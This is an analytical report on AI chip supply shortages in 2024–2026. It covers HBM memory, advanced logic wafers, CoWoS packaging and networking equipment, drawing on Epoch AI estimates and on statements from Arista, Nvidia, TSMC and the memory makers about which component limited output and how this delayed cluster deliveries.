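| Micron | HBM packaging plant, Singapore | Significant contribution in 2027 |
| Micron | First Idaho factory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
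| Micron | Second Idaho factory | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| Micron | First New York factory | Supply from 2030 |

Samsung and SK Hynix also plan to spend more than $500 billion on new South Korean factories over the coming years, according to CSIS.

After a factory produces its first wafers, the maker still has to improve its yields, stack and test the dies to make HBM, and get customers' approval. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expected the new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. TrendForce forecast that HBM shipments, measured in bits, would grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

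Memory makers have also limited supply on purpose. Past shortages ended in gluts that cost them heavily, and IDC (2026) described "deliberate supply discipline" among the large producers, who put profit ahead of volume. The analyst Ben Bajarin said of chipmakers in general that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity" (Tom's Hardware, *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*).

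### How long will the shortage last?

The memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. In July 2026, Samsung said that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would continue through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). In October, SK Hynix forecast a shortage through 2030, citing the growing difficulty of advanced manufacturing and the time needed to build factories.

Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, gave a somewhat earlier date. On November 2, he said that the worst would run through the second quarter of 2027 and that supply and demand would not balance before the second half of 2028. Team Group buys memory chips as well as selling memory products. Its contracts no longer secured enough supply, so it was buying the rest on the open market at 30 to 50 percent above contract prices.

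All of these companies gain when customers believe such forecasts. A buyer who fears years of shortage will accept higher prices and sign a longer contract, and investors will pay more for the seller's shares. On the day SK Hynix listed on Nasdaq in July, its chief executive had already predicted a shortage until 2030, as Roach reported in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). In the third quarter, SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue. Its claim that demand was twice supply may also be overstated, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need.

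The sellers are nevertheless backing their forecasts with money. SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and substantially more in 2027 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). This suggests that its managers believe their forecast, but it also adds to the risk of a glut if they are wrong.

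Forecasters with less to gain were more divided. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell contradicted Samsung, expecting the gap to narrow significantly in 2027, and saw a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for CSIS, Howell (2026) warned of the risk of overcapacity. Shih observed that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

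SK Hynix responds to the overcapacity warning by arguing that new factories no longer increase supply proportionally. HBM needs more processing per gigabyte, and moving to finer circuits adds less capacity than it used to. The rising trade ratio between HBM and DDR5 supports this argument. But these constraints only limit how fast supply can grow, and a glut can also start when demand falls.

The shortage is very likely to continue through the first half of 2027, because almost none of the new factories except M15X will be producing in volume by then. Forecasts for 2028 and later depend mostly on how much the large technology companies spend on AI. If they cut back just as the Yongin and Idaho factories reach full production, memory could go from shortage to surplus within a few quarters.

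## Why did networking equipment run short, and what does it hold up?

Networking equipment ran short because AI clusters grew quickly and switches need some of the same factories and memory as AI chips. A shortage of HBM prevents TSMC from finishing chips, while a shortage of switches or lasers prevents finished chips already in a data centre from working together.

### Two networks in one cluster

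To train a large model, thousands of chips each do part of the same calculation and exchange results after every step. They all have to wait for the slowest exchange, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

Engineers call the network inside a rack the scale-up network. In Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra rack, it consists of 18 NVLink switch chips and thousands of copper cables. Each GPU connects to all 18 switch chips, so data passes through only one switch chip between any two GPUs. Copper cables are cheap and need no lasers, but at NVLink speeds they work only over a few metres.

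The scale-out network links the racks. It needs switches, fibre cables, a network card for each GPU and an optical module at each end of every fibre. A switch contains a switch chip that directs the data, a general-purpose processor, ordinary DRAM, flash memory and a large circuit board.

Some companies also connect clusters at separate sites, because no single site has enough power for all their chips. Arista, a US maker of data-centre switches, calls this scale-across networking. In August 2026, Arista expected scale-across networking to bring in about 30 percent of its AI sales that year, which it put at $3.6 billion or more (Arista Networks, 2026).

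Nvidia's racks come with their scale-up network. On Arista Networks' *ANET Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (May 2026), chief executive Jayshree Ullal said that scale-up networks were still mostly NVLink and that Ethernet versions would arrive mainly in 2027 and 2028. Buyers often order the scale-out network separately from another company, so it can arrive later than the chips.

### Switches and modules for 100,000 chips

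Large networks arrange their switches in tiers. The bottom tier connects to the chips, and each higher tier connects the switches below it. Every switch below the top tier uses half of its ports for links downward and half for links upward. The number of tiers then determines how many chips the network can connect and how many parts it takes:

largest cluster = 2 × (ports per switch ÷ 2) ^ tiers

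switches = chips × (2 × tiers − 1) ÷ ports per switch

optical modules = chips × 2 × tiers

A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 3,900 switches and 600,000 optical modules. This assumes that each switch has 128 ports, that each chip has one connection of 800 gigabits a second, that all the chips can send at full speed at once, and that every link is optical. The cluster needs three tiers of switches because two can connect only 8,192 chips, while three can connect 524,288.

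| Design for 100,000 chips | Tiers | Switches | Optical modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 ports of 800 gigabits per switch | 3 | 3,900 | 600,000 |
| 64 ports of 800 gigabits per switch | 4 | 10,900 | 800,000 |
| Four parallel networks, 512 ports of 200 gigabits per switch | 2 | 2,300 | 400,000 |

The last design splits each chip's connection into four slower links, each to a separate network. Its switches handle the same total traffic as those in the first row but have four times as many ports, so two tiers are enough.

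Real clusters differ from these estimates. Copper links between chips and bottom-tier switches would save 200,000 modules in the first design, while spares and storage connections would add some. Operators can also buy fewer switches if they accept slower links between distant parts of the cluster.

A common type of 800-gigabit module has four lasers, so 600,000 modules would need 2.4 million lasers. Other modules need fewer because they split the light from one laser between several channels.

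Under the same assumptions, an 8,000-chip cluster needs four modules per chip and a 100,000-chip cluster needs six, so demand for modules grew faster than demand for chips as customers built larger clusters. By November 2025, three of Arista's four large AI customers had passed 100,000 GPUs and the fourth was approaching that number, according to Arista Networks (2025).

### Finished chips with no network

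Unlike a GPU missing HBM stacks, a cluster missing a fifth of its switches may still be useful, depending on which switches are late.

In the three-tier design, the bottom two tiers connect the chips in groups of 4,096. The top tier, with about 780 switches, joins 25 of these groups. If only the top tier is late, the owner can serve users or train smaller models on each group but cannot train one model on all 100,000 chips. If a bottom-tier switch is late, 64 chips can exchange data only within their racks, over NVLink.

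A chip designer waiting for HBM has money tied up in logic dies, a small part of a chip's cost, but a cluster owner waiting for switches has already paid for whole chips, including their scarce memory and packaging. Those chips lose value as faster ones come out. In May, Ullal said Arista would accept lower profit margins to secure parts because "we certainly do not want to keep GPUs idle".

Delays can continue after the switches arrive. Arista Networks said that at some sites, thousands of people have to install the cables by hand, which takes several months. Customers also need time to test unfamiliar chips and software, and approving a new AI network, which once took two to four quarters, had come to take six to eight. A building or its power supply can be late too. Arista's calls show that the problem was real, but the company did not estimate how many GPUs were waiting for switches alone.

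### Shared wafers, packaging and memory

The most advanced switch chips come from the same TSMC factories as AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies switch chips to Arista and other equipment makers, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process for its newest switch chips, and Nvidia uses the same process for Rubin. Optical modules usually contain a signal-processing chip that also comes from an advanced factory.

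A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs contains 200,000 GPU logic dies. It also needs about 3,900 scale-out switch chips, 25,000 NVLink switch chips, 100,000 network-card chips and up to 600,000 signal processors. The network-card chips and signal processors are much smaller than a GPU die, so networking takes up a modest share of the wafers. A switch maker still has to compete with far larger customers to reserve those wafers.

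Most switch chips hold data in on-chip memory while forwarding it, so they don't need HBM. But Broadcom's Jericho chips also have HBM beside the logic, which lets a switch store more data when a long-distance link is congested. They therefore compete with AI chips for both HBM and advanced packaging.

Networking could need more packaging capacity later because several companies are developing co-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. In May 2026 Ullal called these designs "science experiments". Arista expected its own version to reach the market between 2028 and 2030, according to AlphaSense's *Arista Networks Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the company's November call.

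Switches also compete with AI chips for memory, though less directly. The general-purpose processor in a switch uses ordinary DRAM, which comes from the same factories that have been converting production lines to HBM. In February 2026, Arista Networks (2026) named a shortage of older DDR4 memory among the reasons its orders for parts might vary. A switch that lacks this memory can't ship, even if its expensive switch chip is ready.

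Manufacturers make most networking lasers in specialised factories from indium phosphide, a crystal that emits light efficiently, so TSMC could not relieve a laser shortage by giving up some of its AI chip wafers. Laser makers have to expand their own factories and improve their yields, and module makers have to test and approve lasers from any new supplier.

### Arista's waits and orders

In November 2025, Arista was waiting 38 to 52 weeks for many components, including memory and switch chips. Its chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, said that demand exceeded what the company could ship, though the shortage was "nothing like 2022", when the pandemic had disrupted supplies of almost every kind of chip. The 2022 shortage was later followed by a downturn in networking sales.

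By May 2026 the wait was "pretty reliably" about 52 weeks, and Arista had to reserve some parts even further ahead. The company reported shortages of wafers, chips, processors, optics and memory, and some suppliers were withdrawing promised deliveries. "At first, we thought it was memory", Ullal said, but the shortage had spread to chip factories generally, and she expected it to last one or two years.

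Arista's purchase commitments, which it says are mostly for chips, more than tripled in 15 months.

| End of | Purchase commitments | Revenue that quarter | Commitments ÷ quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | 1.6 |
| September 2025 | $4.8 billion | $2.3 billion | 2.1 |
| December 2025 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | $8.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 3.3 |
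| June 2026 | $9.7 billion | $3.0 billion | 3.2 |
| September 2026 | $11.4 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.1 |

Until March 2026, commitments grew much faster than sales. A buyer facing longer waits would be expected to increase its commitments this way, because it has to order parts for more quarters at once. After March, commitments grew slightly more slowly than sales, which suggests that waits had stopped getting longer.

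Of the June 2026 total, $9.4 billion was due within 12 months, although Ullal described the commitments as multi-year. That $9.4 billion was about twice Arista's annual cost of sales at the time. The company expected rapid growth, but it was probably also ordering extra in case some deliveries came late.

### How much supply improved in 2026

On the August call, chief operating officer Todd Nightingale reported "significant improvements" in supply. Arista had secured its memory for 2026 and had a clear view of memory supply well into 2027. It had also approved new suppliers and signed multi-year agreements for important components. It could now arrange circuit board and optics capacity over a 12-month window, which made supply more predictable, but Nightingale did not say that parts were arriving in less than a year.

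Arista's sales forecasts also point to better supply. In May, Ullal said the forecast of $11.5 billion for 2026 reflected how much the company could ship as well as demand. Arista raised it to $12.6 billion in August and $13.3 billion in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arista Networks Q3 2026* (2026) reported third-quarter product revenue of $3.19 billion, up from $1.91 billion a year earlier. Some of this 67 percent rise may come from higher prices, and some from equipment that Arista shipped earlier but customers accepted only that quarter, but neither is likely to account for most of it.

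In November, management still cited industry-wide shortages. Inventory had risen from $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion in a quarter, which could mean that supply had improved or that the company had most of the parts for a switch and was waiting for the last one. AlphaSense also noted that the most advanced data-centre products generally had longer lead times than products for ordinary businesses.

Arista's supply may have improved more than the market's because it could afford to pay for priority. Its adjusted operating margin rose to 49.9 percent in the second quarter despite higher component costs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If Arista secured parts that smaller switch makers would otherwise have bought, the shortage eased less across the industry than Arista's progress suggests.

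### Evidence beyond Arista

No public dataset measures networking supply the way Epoch AI measures logic dies, HBM and packaging for AI chips. Arista's figures show how one large buyer fared, but not how many switches, modules or lasers the industry made or how much demand went unmet.

Arista's supply problems give some indirect evidence about Broadcom, because Arista builds switches around Broadcom's chips. In May, Ullal said lead times were Arista's biggest supply problem because factory shortages were delaying chips. But Arista also buys chips from other companies and does not report wait times by supplier.

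Arista's lead times are a poor guide to how long Nvidia's networking customers waited. In November 2025 Ullal recalled two cloud companies whose business Arista could not bid for because they had to buy their network from their GPU supplier. Nvidia can coordinate production of switches and GPUs for customers who buy both from it, so their waits may have been different.

The evidence on lasers and optical modules is weaker still. Arista listed optics among its shortages in May and reported better access in August, but it did not separate lasers from the other parts of a module. *AI Cluster Networking, Explained* (Sean, 2026), published on a small independent site in November, identified the switch chip as the part that still limited supply. This is consistent with Arista's complaints about chip factories in May. If switch chips were still the limit in November, more lasers alone would not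 have put more clusters into operation.

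## Which component limited output, and when?

Packaging probably limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM did later in 2025. HBM was probably still the binding constraint in late 2026, but advanced logic wafers had become almost as hard to get. The best evidence for 2024 and 2025 is a model Epoch AI released in May 2026, which estimates how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its data end in December 2025, so any account of 2026 relies on statements by suppliers and analysts.

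### From chip sales to components

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they make. Epoch AI estimates the number of each type sold per quarter, largely by dividing revenue by an estimated price. It then converts chips into components. The packaging formula appeared earlier, and the other two are similar:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

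The model also corrects for the eight to ten weeks between when a component is used and when the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of a chip's packaging and HBM to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the quarter of the sale. For logic wafers, which TSMC finishes slightly earlier, the shares are 77 and 23 percent.

This correction can change the result a lot when sales are growing. Suppose a designer sells 600,000 chips in one quarter and 900,000 in the next. In the first of those quarters, TSMC starts packaging about 800,000 chips (a third of 600,000 plus two-thirds of 900,000). At 15 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, those chips require about 56,000 wafers, or 86 percent of a quarterly capacity of 65,000. Without the correction, estimated utilization would be 65 percent.

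Some components go into chips that nobody has bought yet. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of it to GPUs. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the value of the GPU inventory by the estimated cost of making each chip, and assumes that about 70 percent of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging. It then adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia built for China but could not sell after the United States tightened its export rules in April 2025.

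Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated wafer price, then scaling up for the roughly 10 percent of capacity that belongs to other companies. TSMC's $8.0 billion of 3-nanometre revenue in the last quarter of 2025, at an estimated $20,000 a wafer, implies 400,000 wafers, compared with 385,000 estimated by the research firm SemiAnalysis. For packaging, Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew in a straight line between year-end estimates. For HBM, it divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's estimated market share, then checks the quarterly results against published annual totals.

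Because most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time picking yields, prices and other values at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median result and the range that contains 90 percent of results.

### Packaging first, then memory

The table gives the four designers' combined share of world supply.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM, by value |
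|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Their share of packaging fell to 83 percent in the second quarter of 2025, as TSMC's new lines opened, and stayed near that level. Their share of HBM was between 64 and 68 percent throughout 2024. Most of the later growth came from Nvidia, which spent about $8.4 billion on HBM in 2024 and $24.3 billion in 2025. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46 to 69 percent.

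The four designers used only about 7 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. Epoch AI considers logic a weaker constraint than packaging or HBM in those years because AI chip designers could still outbid phone and PC makers for wafers.

Epoch AI's figures differ slightly between pages. Its article introducing the data puts the logic share at about 11 percent in both years. A separate Epoch AI estimate for 2025 puts the logic share at 12 percent and the packaging share at more than 90 percent rather than 87, partly because it assumes TSMC makes logic dies 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The table uses figures from the methodology page, which documents the calculation most fully. The differences are too small to change the order in which components became scarce.

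### When a high share is not a shortage

A high share means that AI chip designers bought most of a component, but it doesn't prove that they wanted more. In early 2025, for example, the four designers' share of HBM jumped by 21 percentage points in one quarter, but their purchases rose by only about $0.7 billion. Other buyers' purchases fell by about $1.7 billion, mainly because Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect. HBM could have been just as scarce in late 2024, when more of it went to China.

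Wafer supply could have limited AI chip output even though AI chip designers used just a tenth of the wafers from TSMC's advanced factories. If those factories were full, the designers could get another wafer only by taking it from another customer.

The leftover supply is hard to interpret too. Epoch AI warns that it may include unused capacity, purchases by companies outside the model (such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei), stocks held by manufacturing partners, and errors in the estimates. About 13 percent of CoWoS capacity was left over in 2025. If that capacity sat idle, packaging was no longer limiting output, but if other chip designers used it, packaging could still have been short.

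Both were probably partly true, since CoWoS-S was piling up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still scarce. Packaging may therefore have limited output of Blackwell, which uses CoWoS-L, for some months after the four designers' overall share fell.

Epoch AI calls its CoWoS estimate for the first quarter of 2025 fragile. In a meaningful share of the simulations, the four designers used more packaging than existed, which is impossible. Those runs must have assumed too little capacity, too much demand, or demand in the wrong quarter. The 99 percent figure is therefore best read as "nearly all". The annual figures are firmer, because estimated demand for 2025 as a whole almost never exceeded CoWoS supply and exceeded HBM supply in about 5 percent of simulations.

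The 97 percent figure for HBM in late 2025 depends heavily on how much HBM Nvidia had in storage. Epoch AI's middle assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of unused HBM in January 2026 and had bought $1 billion of it in the last quarter of 2025. Without those purchases, the four designers' share would have been about 88 percent. The case for a shortage in late 2025 would hold even if the true share were well below 97 percent, because Nvidia's unused HBM was only about two weeks' supply, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025.

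Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's model. JP Morgan put Nvidia's 2024 use of CoWoS at 192,000 wafers, compared with the model's 187,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 96,000 wafers compared with 81,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom helped design for other companies. For HBM, TrendForce's estimates for the four designers add up to 95 percent of the 2025 market, compared with Epoch AI's 90 percent. These checks are not fully independent, since the trade site SemiWiki, for example, provided some of the model's capacity estimates and some of the figures Epoch AI compared with its results.

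### The move to 3-nanometre wafers

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin and new chips from Google and Amazon moved to the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC had until then used mainly for phone and PC chips. The processors and switch chips that go into the same racks also moved to 3-nanometre.

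*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a March analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Those figures include server processors and networking chips. Epoch AI's 10 percent covers only AI chips and combines the 3- and 5-nanometre processes, so the two estimates don't measure the same increase.

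The increase in AI's share of wafers still matters, because AI chip designers can expand their supply less by outbidding other customers once they use most of the wafers themselves. With a 10 percent share, they could double their supply by taking a ninth of everyone else's wafers, but with 60 percent, taking all the remaining wafers would add only two-thirds.

The best-known figure for the logic shortage comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who said at an awards ceremony in November 2025 that advanced-node capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). Wei did not say which processes he meant, and TSMC counts everything from 7 nanometres down as advanced. The figure also reflects customers' plans, which can be larger than their orders.

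His later remarks are also hard to quantify. In June 2026 he called supply "a little bit tight", as Wang reported. Six weeks later he said the capacity gap was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

Prices and factory output are better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 133,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in late 2025. TSMC raised its capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 a month in the second quarter of 2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company still could not fill all its orders and planned to raise prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of the year.

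TSMC had been slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues found that it then lacked cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor that houses chipmaking equipment. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to remain short of wafers for about two years. According to 张, TSMC said on its October results call that it had brought forward volume production at its second Arizona factory, but only to the third quarter of 2027.

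Other chipmakers offered limited relief. Samsung, which also makes logic chips for outside customers, expected demand for its processes at 8 nanometres and below to exceed its capacity (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*).

Phones were the most likely source of extra logic wafers, because phone makers would need fewer if the memory shortage reduced phone sales. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is only about six GPUs per wafer, which seems low even after allowing for failed dies, so the actual number of GPUs could be higher. But 700,000 Rubin GPUs would also need 5.6 million HBM stacks, and memory makers had none to spare.

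### Memory or logic in late 2026?

Analysts disagreed about which shortage mattered most. In March, Chiam and colleagues called the combination of logic and memory factories the dominant bottleneck. They described 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and memory as the next. In July, Cortex Advisory argued in *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) that HBM was the limit, and that Nvidia's approval of suppliers now mattered more than their capacity.

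Nvidia's approval of a supplier's memory affects how it divides its orders. Early estimates cited by Cortex Advisory put SK Hynix's share of the HBM for Rubin at 60 to 70 percent and Samsung's at 20 to 30 percent. But Nvidia had approved HBM4 from all three makers in June, so it had no other major supplier to add. By October, according to 권, Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027 and was still receiving requests for more, which points to a shortage of manufacturing capacity.

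The strongest evidence that HBM limited output is the move to shorter stacks, because putting less memory on each chip would not yield more chips if logic dies were the limit. However, Nvidia reportedly had other reasons for the change, and SK Hynix, which attributed it to scarce HBM, has an interest in that explanation.

SK Hynix's contracts partly support its claims. Fourteen customers had signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements include deposits, according to 董, which makes inflated orders less likely. SK Hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that included orders still under negotiation. The contracts are good evidence that customers would take most of what SK Hynix could make, but they don't establish the company's claim that demand was twice supply.

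Packaging was also short. Chen reported in September that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all tight. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of logic wafers, because extra packaging lines would be useless without dies to package. If so, packaging lines were full partly because logic wafers were short. But Wei said in July that packaging was limiting his customers' growth, which suggests that TSMC had not matched packaging capacity to wafer supply perfectly.

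The component that limited output may also have differed between companies. Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and Amazon had recently gained more 3-nanometre wafers, according to Chen. A designer with plenty of wafers could still have been waiting for HBM, while a smaller competitor could have had enough HBM but too few wafers.

Output grew despite these shortages. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Nvidia was evidently getting large numbers of 3-nanometre wafers, so memory was more likely than logic to have limited its output.

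It is well established that memory, advanced logic and packaging were all short in late 2026. The evidence that HBM was the tightest is weaker, because it comes mostly from companies that sell HBM and from reports about one customer. If memory makers had suddenly produced 10 percent more HBM, chip output would probably have risen by less than 10 percent, because some designers would have run out of logic wafers or packaging.

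## How did shortages change when AI clusters were delivered?

Shortages of packaging and memory delayed AI clusters mostly by making orders wait before production began. A chip can be working in a data centre about four months after TSMC finishes its logic wafer, if nothing else is late. The best-documented delay to a new product, that of Nvidia's Blackwell, began with a design fault rather than a shortage.

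### From wafer to working cluster

In Epoch AI's model, a chip is sold 10 weeks after its logic wafer is finished, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Packaging starts 8 weeks before the sale, with a range of 6 to 10 weeks.

After the sale, a contract manufacturer builds the chip into a server or rack. The owner then installs the racks, connects the network and tests the cluster. Large cloud companies got Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which combine Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own processors, into use in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks had taken (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a longer gap, of several months, between Nvidia selling chips and OpenAI being able to use them. That gap probably includes server assembly and waits for buildings.

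The calendar below follows a chip sold on September 30, 2026. It assumes four weeks for server assembly and delivery and four more for installation.

| Step | Weeks from sale | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC finishes the logic wafer | −10 | July 22 |
| Packaging begins | −8 | August 5 |
| The designer sells the chip | 0 | September 30 |
| The rack reaches the data centre | +4 | October 28 |
| The cluster starts work | +8 | November 25 |

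Two of these steps need several things to be ready at once:

packaging starts = the latest of (logic dies tested, HBM delivered, packaging line free)

cluster starts = the latest of (racks installed, network connected, building and power ready)

The effect of a delay therefore depends on what else is late.

| Problem | Effect on the November 25 start |
|---|---|
| HBM is three weeks late and the designer has none in stock | Three weeks late |
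| HBM is three weeks late and the designer has two weeks' stock | One week late |
| Network is three weeks late | Three weeks late |
| Network is three weeks late and power is five weeks late | Five weeks late |
| Packaging yield falls from 90 to 75 percent | First chips on time, but a 10-week production run takes 12 weeks |
| Final tests reveal a fault in the logic die | Months late, because TSMC has to make new wafers |

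In a shortage, most of the wait comes before this calendar begins, while the order is queued for production. Networking parts sometimes have to be ordered even earlier than chips. A switch maker facing a 52-week wait for components, as Arista was in May 2026, has to order them nearly eight months before TSMC finishes the logic wafers for the same cluster.

### The H100 queue of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia began selling the H100 in the third quarter of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT sharply increased demand for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 that quarter and 151,000 in the second quarter of 2023. Sales of the H100 and the similar H200 reached 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023 and peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024.

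Large orders took months or years to arrive, but the delivery dates Nvidia promised to H100 buyers are not public, so it is hard to say how late the orders were.

A customer's wait depends on how many orders are ahead of it and how quickly output grows. Suppose a company ordered H100s at the end of June 2023, with orders for 500,000 chips ahead of it. At the second quarter's rate of sales, it would have waited about 10 months. Because sales rose quickly, it would have waited less than five.

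Packaging capacity probably limited how fast Nvidia's AI chip sales grew in 2024. Nvidia sold about 466,000 AI chips of all types in the last quarter of 2023 and 1.21 million in the same quarter of 2024, a 2.6-fold increase. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's packaging capacity grew by the same factor during 2024. The exact match is partly luck, because chip sizes differ and sales trail packaging by about two months, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that packaging capacity was almost fully used in late 2024.

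### Blackwell's redesign and slow racks

In May 2024 Nvidia told investors that it would start shipping Blackwell in the quarter ending that July and increase production in the following quarter. In August it postponed the increase by about three months, to the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 201,000 B200s, the first large-volume Blackwell GPU, in the last three months of 2024.

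Low yields caused this delay. Too few Blackwell packages worked until Nvidia changed a mask, the patterned plate a lithography machine uses to print one layer of a chip. TSMC then had to print wafers with the new mask, and an advanced wafer takes months to pass through the factory.

A design fault delays one product, while a component shortage delays every product that needs the component. Blackwell was late because of a design fault, but Nvidia still sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter. More packaging lines would not have fixed the fault, though Blackwell's failed packages did make the shortage worse.

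Blackwell's racks caused further trouble. They needed liquid cooling, which most earlier Nvidia servers did not. *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, a personal blog post by Alderson, described widespread reports of leaks and overheating that slowed installation, along with many rumours. This is weak evidence. Experienced cloud companies needed two months to get the racks working, which is consistent with the post, but that figure doesn't separate cooling problems from others.

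As yields improved in 2025, component supply became the main limit. By late 2025 Nvidia reportedly had unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwell chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress. That was about three times as many AI chips as Nvidia had sold in the last quarter of 2024. The paper also cites reports that Nvidia had confirmed that oversubscribed CoWoS capacity and limited HBM caused the backlog.

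### Rubin came on time, but in short supply

Nvidia released Rubin in the second half of 2026, as planned. It began increasing production of the components in the spring and shipped the first racks for revenue in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. TSMC had to begin packaging the GPUs for those racks by about June, so the memory makers had to have working HBM4 by then.

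Nvidia also met its first sales target for Vera Rubin. In August it forecast that Rubin would bring in about a fifth of data-centre revenue, or roughly $20 billion, in the quarter ending in October, and Shilov reported Rubin sales of that amount in November. Nvidia reported total data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, above the roughly $99 billion its August forecast implied. Since Rubin sales were close to plan, most of the extra revenue must have come from other products.

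Customers still could not get as many chips as they wanted. IFP reported that in March 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, predicted at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027 and said "we are going to be short". Even when Nvidia launched a product on schedule, a company at the back of the queue could wait a long time for it.

Cutting installation time from two months to one made every Rubin cluster ready about four weeks earlier, without any extra memory or packaging.

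### Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs with partners, mainly Broadcom, which arranges for TSMC to make them. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis told clients that TPU orders for 2026 had risen sharply because Google was going to sell systems to outside customers. The AI developer Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. But late in 2025 TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging capacity it had requested through Broadcom.

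Deliveries increased most in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because newer models made up more of the shipments.

Based on Epoch AI's usual timing, about two-thirds of those chips entered packaging in the second quarter. That was eight to 10 months after the surge in orders, roughly the time TSMC needs to obtain equipment for a new packaging line. The timing suggests that Google had to wait for new lines, but a new TPU model could also explain it. Production of a new model can rise suddenly once yields improve, and Broadcom began shipping one, the TPU 8i, around the same time, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

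The increase still left Google behind the more ambitious forecasts. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reported that forecasts of TPU production in 2026 had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 1.7 million for the first three quarters. Even if shipments rose another 65 percent in the fourth quarter, the year's total would be about 3 million.

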